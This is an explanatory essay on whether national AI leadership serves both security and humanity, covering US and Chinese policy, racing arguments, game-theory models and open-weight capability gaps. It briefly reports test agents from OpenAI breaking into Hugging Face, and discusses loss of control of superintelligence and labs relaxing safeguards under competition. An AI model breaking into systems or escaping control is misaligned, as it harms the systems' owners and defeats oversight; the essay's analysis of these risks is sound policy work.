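# AI leadership, national security and science for humanity's benefit

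## What is the argument that AI leadership serves both security and humanity?

AI leadership means being ahead of other countries in artificial intelligence. Governments treat it as a matter of national security because armies, intelligence services and economies now use AI. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American officials have long argued that the United States must lead to be safe, and many add that its lead will also benefit the rest of the world, partly through faster science. Chinese leaders object to the idea of one dominant country, but they also describe China's own progress in AI as good for everyone.

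Few speakers set out the whole argument in order. Its steps are these:

1. Leading in AI makes a country more secure.
2. Leadership speeds up science.
3. The resulting knowledge reaches the rest of the world.
4. Protecting the lead does not undo steps 2 and 3.
5. Competing for the lead leaves room for enough safety work.

If all five steps hold, a government that pursues the lead in AI serves both its own citizens and everyone else. The claim about security rests mainly on step 1. The claim about humanity needs both steps 2 and 3, because a country could lead and discover a great deal but keep it to itself, leaving foreigners no better off. Steps 4 and 5 concern the damage a government might do to science or safety while trying to stay ahead.

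A modest version of Step 1 is that better AI helps a country defend its networks and avoid surprises. An ambitious version is that AI leadership would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Both versions face the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind. If rivals answer every gain with a programme of their own, a country can have a real lead and still gain little safety from it.

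Step 2 requires comparing one country's lead with the alternatives, which speakers rarely do. Science might advance faster under that country's lead than under a rival's, but still more slowly than if several countries were equally advanced and shared their results.

Step 3 depends largely on the form the knowledge takes. A published theorem is a public good because many people can use it without using it up, and it is hard to exclude anyone. A model that a company runs on its own servers is different, since the company can charge for it or cut a user off. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is closer to the theorem, at least for people who have the hardware to run it.

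The two halves of the argument can conflict at step 4. Much AI research is dual use, with both civilian and military applications, so a government that fears its rivals has a reason to restrict access to it. It can impose secrecy, screen foreign researchers, or use export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. These measures all slow the spread of knowledge, and screening may also keep out people who would have produced some of it.

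Step 5 concerns cooperative safety work, which is research, testing, incident reporting or rule-making that aims to reduce AI risks and that companies or countries, including rivals, share. Critics worry that race framing, the practice of describing AI development as a contest between countries that one side must win, crowds out this work, meaning that competition leads to less of it than there would otherwise have been. The claim is hard to test because even if safety work grows every year, it might have grown faster without the race.

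### Four senses of leadership

A country's "leadership" in AI can mean being ahead in any of four things. One is the capability of its best models. President Biden's economic adviser Lael Brainard meant this in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard* (2024), when she called leadership in the most advanced models vital for national security. Another is adoption, or how widely people, firms and public agencies use the models, at home or abroad. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration said the bottleneck is less the supply of models than their slow uptake in large organisations, with health care among the slowest sectors.

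A country leads in standards when others follow its technical rules or build on its products by default. Officials wrote in the same plan that open-weight models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and academic research. The last sense of leadership is military use. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump promised to achieve "technological overmatch" by giving soldiers and intelligence officers quick access to frontier models.

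A country can lead in training AI models without leading in their use at home or abroad. It may train the best model in the world while its hospitals barely use it, and a rival some months behind may give away a cheaper model that much of the world builds on.

When the White House (2025) announced the Action Plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio used several senses of AI leadership within a few sentences. He said America had to remain the "dominant force" in AI for the sake of prosperity and security, which most listeners would take as a claim about capability and perhaps also military use. He then said the plan's goals would ensure that America set the "technological gold standard worldwide", which is about standards, and that "the world continues to run on American technology", which is about adoption abroad. He did not explain how these claims were linked. America could have a military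 edge even if Brazilian firms did not run American software, and their choice of software is weak evidence about the military balance.

The shift between senses of "leadership" matters because the steps depend on different ones. Step 1 is mostly about capability and military use. Step 2 requires scientists to have capable models, which is a particular kind of adoption, and step 3 requires people in other countries to have access to what those scientists find. Proof that American companies have the best models would support step 1 but do very little for step 3.

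### From Bush's report to the Action Plan

The American template dates from July 1945, when Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed the government's wartime research office, answered President Roosevelt's letter asking what should become of wartime science in peacetime. Bush's reply, *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945), treated the link between science and security as a plain lesson of the war. It cited radar and the fight against German submarines, where the margin of success had been "dangerously small", and concluded that civilian scientists must go on doing military research. This is step 1, with science in place of AI. For step 2, Bush argued that a continuous flow of new knowledge was necessary "to maintain a position of world leadership", whereas current speakers expect leadership to produce the science.

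Bush listed mostly American benefits, such as jobs, health and defence, but he also wanted the government to promote the international flow of scientific information, partly so that American scientists could keep up with work abroad and partly for good relations. The history he gave is fairly good evidence for step 3. He wrote that American inventors in the nineteenth century had built largely on the basic discoveries of European scientists, so the United States gained from science in which it did not lead. Bush drew a different lesson, because Europe was in ruins when he wrote and he thought a nation that depended on others for basic knowledge would be slow in industry and weak in trade.

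Bush treated step 4 as a real problem. Roosevelt's letter had asked how to make wartime findings known to the world as soon as military security allowed. Bush answered that some information had to stay secret but that most should be released once the enemy could no longer use it in the war, and he proposed a board of army, navy and civilian scientific members to select what to release. He also wanted to lift the rigid wartime controls so that researchers could again choose their own subjects. He thus separated secret weapons research from open basic research. That separation is much harder to make with a general-purpose model that serves both chemists and armies. Roosevelt's four questions did not include safety, the subject of step 5.

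Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, after years of debate. According to Carnegie Science, Bush's combination of public money, independent researchers and merit review became the template for American science policy for the rest of the century.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence applied the argument to AI in its *Final Report* (2021). Congress had set up the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. One half of the report dealt with defending the country and the other with winning a technology competition, above all against China. The commissioners asserted step 1 outright and warned that the United States was unprepared. For step 2, they urged the government to raise its non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. For step 3, they looked mainly to a technology coalition with allies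 and other democracies. They assumed step 4 when they recommended both tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment and easier immigration for skilled researchers. On step 5, they saw some room for agreement with rivals and proposed that the United States seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

Biden's memorandum of 24 October 2024, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), joined leadership, security and safety in its full title. Biden directly stated the first step of the argument, that leadership would help national security by enabling military and intelligence applications, spurring growth and avoiding strategic surprise.

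Biden's case for humanity differed from steps 2 and 3. He wrote that American leadership had global benefits because it allowed like-minded parties to work together to reduce the risks of misuse and accidents, prevent the unchecked spread of digital authoritarianism and prioritise vital research. Only the research has much to do with science. The other benefits depend on who would lead if the United States did not. Biden warned that if the country gave up its edge, safety, human rights and democratic norms would erode worldwide. That could be true even if countries never shared any discoveries, and it will persuade only people who already trust American power more than the alternative.

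The same memorandum shows the strain in step 4. Biden made the entry of highly skilled foreigners a national security priority, and he told the National Science Foundation to spread computing power and data among universities, non-profits and independent researchers, including trusted foreign collaborators. But in the section on foreign intelligence, he listed research collaborations among the ways competitors had collected American scientific insights. He also went further than step 5 requires by claiming that safety testing would help preserve the lead, and he made the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute the main government contact for voluntary tests of frontier models.

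The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July under the heading *Winning the Race*. On its opening page, President Trump linked a "new frontier of scientific discovery" to a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The first phrase echoes Bush, whether deliberately or not. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote in the introduction that the AI race was "America's to win". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, read this as making dominance foundational to national security, a strong form of step 1. In an executive order of January 2025, Trump had already described global AI dominance as a means to human flourishing, competitiveness and security. The Department of War quoted that order in its AI strategy, then turned immediately to the future character of warfare.

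The administration's proposals on science were more careful than its slogans. In the text preserved by AGORA, officials wrote that AI-enabled predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments. Step 2 would therefore require automated laboratories and large datasets as well as models. Two of their proposals are relevant to step 3: support for open-weight models, and a requirement that federally funded researchers disclose the non-sensitive, non-proprietary datasets that AI models use in their work. Their reasons were largely national, since they wanted leading open models "founded on American values". For step 5, they asked for research on control, robustness and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), mainly because unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence. They also wanted companies free of "red tape". The plan assumes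 that pursuing the lead will itself create a motive to build reliable systems, with little help from regulation.

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum in June 2026 and replaced it with NSPM-11. The White House promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Trump kept some research on reliability and control, tied to military missions and constitutional protections, and gave part of the security work to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme for AI in science. He dropped Biden's claim about global benefits. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the benefits of leadership go "to the American people". The omission of humanity may reflect the directive's military and intelligence readers more than its policy.

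### Trump in Shenzhen and Xi in Shanghai

The claim about the world reappeared five months later in Trump's speech to foreign leaders on 19 November 2026, at the Shenzhen summit of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quoted him at length. He used the term "superintelligence", which Infobae's *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026) explained is his administration's word for AI in general; researchers usually reserve it for systems far beyond human ability. The Chinese counterpart is Xi's (2026) *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech given on 17 July to the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI gathering.

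| Subject | Trump | Xi |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The United States is "the world leader in superintelligence" | AI should be no "solo performance by a single country" but "a symphony of international cooperation" |
| Who gains | "people all around the globe", through prosperity and growth | All countries, with special help for developing ones |
| International rules | Opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" | A global framework "at an early date", with an important role for the United Nations |
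| Risks | "some bad elements", which need careful management | A need for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with AI "always under human control" |

Trump said the world already benefits, but the only mechanism he gave was American invention. Growth abroad could come from sales of American services, in which case foreign customers would use the technology without gaining the knowledge behind it, which is what step 3 concerns. His position on rules makes step 5 depend on companies, national governments and whatever rivals agree to do voluntarily. That position is also vague, because "globalist regulation" could mean only a treaty that caps development, or it could also cover a shared testing standard. In News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he calls the technology "almost completely good" but urges great care with the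 rest. According to Infobae, he was due to meet Xi and Vladimir Putin later the same day, with coordination on AI among the subjects.

Xi also linked AI to national strength in his speech. Speaking at the start of a new Five-Year Plan, he valued China's core smart-economy industries at one trillion yuan or more and called intelligent manufacturing a "shining hallmark of Chinese modernization". Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) described AI as a pillar of Chinese industrial policy, with state investment in everything from chips to consumer products. Like American officials, Xi then turned to the benefits for other countries. He said China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI", and announced 5,000 training opportunities for developing countries over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. An economist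 would hesitate to call these public goods, because training places are limited and a system for 30 countries leaves out the rest. They are closer to foreign aid, which can still be valuable.

The clearest disagreement is over step 4. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, while Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. Xi's preference for openness suits China's position, since a country that is behind has less to lose by sharing. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Chinese developers are trying to close the gap with American companies through cheaper open-source models. The speech does not show whether Beijing would still favor openness if it were ahead.

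Other governments are already joining groups around China and the United States. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Qatar and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable. For a country outside both groups, step 3 depends on what the leading countries and their companies choose to publish, give away or sell.

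## Does being ahead in AI make a country safer?

On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of the claim in step 1, that leadership makes a country more secure. He told CNBC that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He had gone further in June, when he ranked the risk of China getting ahead in AI above safety and job losses, and said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

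The Chinese foreign ministry gave another reason for the talks, saying that the two leading AI powers need to work together. Outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. Bessent's claim about defence is easier to test, because it depends on what the models can do and who has them.

### What sort of lead each benefit requires

A lead in AI helps with cyber defence if defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers' tools can exploit them. A lead of a few months could be enough. But the people who run hospitals, banks and power grids must have the better tools too, so the country needs to lead in adoption as well as capability.

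Military advantage takes longer to build. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that states could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use that work to argue that military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. On this view, a country's lead in AI models has to last long enough for its factories and armies to use it.

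A government may also want to deny its rivals a decisive strategic advantage, which may not require leading at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine levels of AI capability and suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one that is only slightly behind. If that is right, a country in close second is safe from domination. If instead a single step brings dominance, a country has to take that step first, and a lead of weeks might determine which country dominates.

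Finally, a country that is ahead could use its lead to improve safety, by testing a system for longer or holding it back until researchers know how to control it. This works only if the lead lasts longer than the delay and the country is willing to use it up.

### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued strongly in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that being ahead in AI matters for national security. He predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He thought China was still in the contest and that the survival of the free world was at stake. Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme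 like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that at least matches people across all intellectual tasks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the position from four assumptions:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it while competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
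- Some rival is already racing or is likely to start.

They add three supporting arguments that people make. The first is that AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so it is better to have it sooner. The second is that researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them, in which case slower development would also slow safety research. The third is that AI systems that do AI research might produce an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation quickly builds a better one.

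The intelligence explosion matters most for step 1 because it could turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not rule it out, but they point out that a government must stay in control of its AI systems to gain any advantage from them, and that very fast progress makes this harder. An American laboratory could win the race and the American government could still be unable to control the systems it built.

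Aschenbrenner's conclusion follows fairly naturally if one accepts that the winner will dominate everyone else. Trump expressed the same thought on the day of Bessent's interview, when he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026). "SI" is his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence.

### How a race can leave its leader less safe

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) shows how far specialists disagree about the security dilemma in AI. In this collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that states will assume the worst when they cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive. This is harder to tell with AI than it was with nuclear weapons, because nobody can count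 models from a satellite as they could count missiles, and private companies do much of the work on their own timetables.

Kreps concludes from this that a faster race might be safer, because she thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. For that to work, rivals would need to be able to follow each other's progress through published test results and estimates of computing power. She also suggests that AGI might help leaders foresee how a crisis would escalate. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

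The editors note that the dispute depends partly on whether competition makes transparency less likely. Kreps acknowledges that a state hoping for a temporary edge may prefer secrecy, and that a state could lose out if it alone discloses. Her argument therefore supports disclosure somewhat more strongly than speed.

A rival may also decide to strike first. If Chinese leaders believed that an American system could soon disable their nuclear forces, they might attack data centres or chip factories while they still could. It is doubtful that AI could disable those forces. The editors report that James Fearon, another contributor, expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to survive AGI, because no country could test a disarming strike in realistic conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect its systems from networks. But they also report Karl Mueller's point that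 leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it wrongly expected to lose its deterrent.

Theft would reduce the value of a lead without any fighting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of security for AI developers, on which a company at level five can withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. They put AI companies at about level two or three and think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes would raise them to level four. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation that requires only ordinary paid access. Theft does not remove every advantage, though. Brundage notes that a state with stolen models would still be limited by the computing power it has to adapt and run them.

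The remaining danger is that the developers lose control of the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain how racing contributes to this danger. In the model, the "safety range" is the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, and the "capability frontier" is the level it has reached. Safety research raises the safety range. Tests show when the frontier is about to pass the safety range, but they are of little use unless the developer can then stop, and a developer that stops during a race risks falling behind. Racing also reduces the time available for research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

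### The Manhattan Trap, premise by premise

Katzke and Futerman combine these dangers into a single argument. They do not defend the assumptions behind the race. They accept them and ask what else follows. Their argument runs:

1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage.
2. States act rationally, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean.
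3. A state's rivals will therefore see its project as a threat to their existence, which gives them reason to attack it, sabotage it or steal from it.
4. Losing control of a system that could defeat the great powers would be catastrophic, and the sudden progress that premise 1 requires makes this more likely.
5. Even if the system stays under control, the few people who command it will have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.
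6. States should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and will race only if they expect others to.

The first premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. Katzke and Futerman say superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains or interfere in time. It would also have to destroy a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Anyone who agrees with Fearon about nuclear weapons will reject the premise, and with it the main military reason to race.

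On the third point, Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a leader might avoid provoking an attack. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then they would not be racing and the leader would have no need to hurry. The leader might keep its project secret, which they consider unlikely given the data centres, electricity and staff involved. Finally, its rivals might believe they could still win, but that requires a close race, which would leave the leader no spare time for safety. Espionage creates a similar problem, because rivals will keep pace if they can steal the work and will have more reason to use force if they can't.

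This is the most original part of the paper, and it counts against any promise that a country can take a commanding lead while its rival stays calm. But it does not show that an attack is probable, because a state that puts survival first would also fear how a nuclear-armed United States might retaliate. Katzke and Futerman answer that such a state might risk a limited attack, perhaps a cyberattack, in the hope of containing the response. Their evidence includes a war game in which the players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to military conflict, though those players had no real cities at risk.

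The fourth step is persuasive given its premise, because someone who expects AI to overwhelm every army on earth cannot treat losing control of it as a minor accident. The fifth changes what counts as success, because winning could protect the American government from China and still leave citizens less safe from their own rulers. Aschenbrenner and others want America to win because it is a liberal democracy, but Katzke and Futerman reply that a fast, secret project would put great power in the hands of one company, project leader or part of the security establishment.

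The argument applies to a race for superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman say the United States can seek a general technological advantage without one. Nor does the argument weaken Bessent's case for better cyber defence. But the same laboratories and data centres serve both aims, so a Chinese official who hears that victory goes to whoever gets superintelligence first has little reason to assume that Washington wants only a general advantage.

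### When is it rational to hold back?

The last step draws on game theory: Katzke and Futerman think the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by holding back as long as the other does too. They give each side 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

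If p is the probability that the rival holds back, these numbers make restraint worth 10p and racing worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, about 11 per cent. A government could rationally hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race, which is why Katzke and Futerman believe verification doesn't need to be close to perfect.

However, the result depends heavily on the 0, the score for being at an adversary's mercy. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state treats this as a worst case, yet they score it only one point below a mutual race. If the 0 were −50 and the other scores stayed the same, restraint would be better only if p were above about 86 per cent. They could reply that a race might end just as badly, in war or loss of control, and that its score should fall too. The disagreement is about how far apart these two scores should be.

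Another of their examples shows how a careful government could end up racing. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination. If they regard those outcomes as equally bad, they will build it despite the 10 per cent risk to humanity.

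Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma more gradually, through four decision matrices. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and change one payoff at a time. They ask readers to focus on how the outcomes rank, not on the exact figures.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back (each) | Lone racer | Rival of a lone racer | Both race (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
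| The racing view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

A mutual race is worse in the second matrix, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third matrix, which is true only of strict dominance. Racing gives the same 3 points as restraint if the rival holds back, and 1 point instead of 0 if the rival races. It is therefore never the worse choice, and a cautious government would still race.

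The argument therefore depends on the fourth matrix, where the payoff for mutual restraint rises to 5 points because the two sides cooperate by sharing safety research and reducing the risk of war. A government that slows down with no agreement and no way to check on its rival is still in the third matrix.

The main replies to the critics are strongest here. A rival may race regardless, and restraint without verification may hand it the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, a certainty they consider unrealistic. They argue that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race, but concede that if nations cannot agree to cooperate and AGI promises dominance, racing looks like one of the few ways to protect themselves. The other way they discuss is deterrence through the threat of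 sabotage, which they find risky and probably temporary.

In 2025 they argued that no race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. They cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had found no evidence in Chinese rhetoric or investment that China was racing to AGI. The argument is harder to make now, at least about the United States. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said "We must stay ahead" and called the contest a race.

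Specialists who use the same theory disagree about verification. Katzke and Futerman rely on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when it is not spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous, visible data centres and nobody would yet be using its product. In the RAND collection, according to its editors, Vaynman and Volpe themselves place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so closely entwined that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets.

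Katzke and Futerman's distinction seems fragile. A data centre that trains the next commercial model could probably also train its much more dangerous successor. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that more efficient methods could make the largest data centres unnecessary. In any case, there is little to verify at present. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but no written statement includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

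### How many months ahead?

No one publishes a direct measurement of the American lead over China. The best available substitute is the gap between closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, and the strongest open-weight models. The leading closed models are American, while the leading open-weight ones come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. To measure the gap, an evaluator tests a new open-weight model, finds the closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their release dates.

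Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's findings, has the most recent estimate, from October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, has the latest estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a DeepSeek model in April, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

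| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the test covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Combined measure of capability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | Index of overall capability | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber skills and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber capability | 6 to 7 |

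The measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on the test. On AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as a closed model released five months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. On CAISI's combined measure, it was about eight months behind. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell from them whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

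A lag of months can also hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded so far, in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. In an early check, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. Forkast (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, against an average of 76.2 per cent for American frontier models and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2.

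These estimates exclude models that companies or armies keep private, so the real gap between the two countries could be wider or narrower. They also do not measure adoption or military use. AISI's own estimate of the gap in cyber capability fell from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven. Epoch's estimate for overall capability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four the following May. Its later figure of six to seven months is for cyber alone, so it does not show that the overall gap has grown. Together, the estimates suggest that Chinese developers have stayed within a year of the frontier without overtaking it.

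The lead in chips may be longer. Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" there, though he was defending American export controls at the time.

### What a lead of months can do

The argument that a lead makes a country safer fits cyber defence best. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. A gap of four to seven months is useful for that, but only if the fixes reach people quickly. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes, which the developers had published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. They did not need the best model, since the fixes revealed the weaknesses. Attackers may also care more about price than quality.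 AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Bessent also overstates how neatly attack and defence divide by country. He said that any AI-based attack one sees comes from Chinese models. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. One incident does not settle the matter, and a critic quoted in the article replied that criminals adapt within a week while a hospital cannot. Still, the incident shows that being ahead does not protect the leader from its own accidents, and that a defender may get by with a model that is some months old.

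A lead of months in AI matters less on the battlefield. An army can install new software quickly, so a better model might soon help with intelligence analysis or cyber operations. But new weapons usually take years to buy and field, and by then a follower half a year behind will have models as good as those the leader started with. America's advantage in chips may matter more here than its advantage in models, because chips determine how many copies of a system each side can run. America would also keep its advantage in chips if a model were stolen.

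If AI develops gradually, America's current lead over China is probably too small to be decisive, and the same would be true of a Chinese lead of that size. A government could then protect itself by staying close to the frontier, which costs less and frightens rivals less than trying to dominate. If progress becomes explosive, a six-month lead could be decisive, but it would also be at its most fragile, because a spy could end it in a day and a rival would have the strongest reason to attack. The argument that a country needs to be first therefore depends on the scenario in which a lead is hardest to hold safely.

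A six-month lead gives a country a modest amount of time for safety work, and it can use that time only once. Companies, however, decide when to release models. An American laboratory that pauses may lose customers to another American laboratory long before a Chinese one catches up, so the country can use its lead for safety only if the leading companies slow down together or the government makes them. Brundage saw little sign of this in 2025. Companies were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did.

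## Does national leadership produce science that the whole world can use?

A lead of a few months in AI could speed up research, though it may not win a war. If the researchers publish what they find, their findings become a public good, open to chemists in Nairobi as well as Boston.

This means that a government can help foreigners without intending to. Suppose a research project costs $100 million, and its results are worth $150 million to the United States and $600 million to everyone else. Self-interest alone gives the American government reason to pay for it, and other countries get their $600 million benefit free. More generally, a country will fund any project that is worth more to it than the project costs, whatever the results are worth abroad. Step 3, the claim that the knowledge reaches the rest of the world, therefore does not depend on the leading country being generous.

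But if the same project were worth only $80 million to Americans, their government would not fund it, although the world would get $680 million of benefit at a cost of $100 million. A leading country will tend to study its own problems, and a disease that is rare in rich countries will get little attention however many people it kills elsewhere.

The formula also doesn't require the paying country to be ahead of anyone. A published result is worth as much to a Kenyan if it comes from Denmark as if it comes from the leading country. The public-good argument shows that the world gains from research, but national leadership adds to that gain only if it produces more or better research than there would otherwise have been.

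### Results, tools and capacity

AI complicates the argument because discoveries now often come from systems that could make more. A country or company can share its results, such as a proof or a protein structure. It can also share the tools that produced them, such as a trained model, its code and its data. Or it can help others acquire the trained people, computers, laboratories and reliable electricity needed to use those results and tools.

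Sharing scientific tools matters because it lets other people choose which questions to study. If American researchers share their model as well as their findings, a Kenyan laboratory can work on the diseases its own patients have, instead of only getting answers to questions the Americans chose.

Capacity is the hardest of the three to share because it is mostly not a public good. An hour on a supercomputer that goes to one team is not available to another. Capacity also affects how much a country can gain from the part that is free. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that companies need to do their own research to be able to use other people's, an ability they called absorptive capacity. The same is probably true of countries.

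### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced a very large set of new mathematical results from an internal frontier model, without releasing the model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had started training the model only on 28 August, according to its earlier statement *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation. It published 722 manuscripts in 372 families, where a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

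OpenAI released its AI-written maths manuscripts under an open-source licence but did not disclose the model's name or the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI estimated the computing power and says it is working to release the model, but has given no date.

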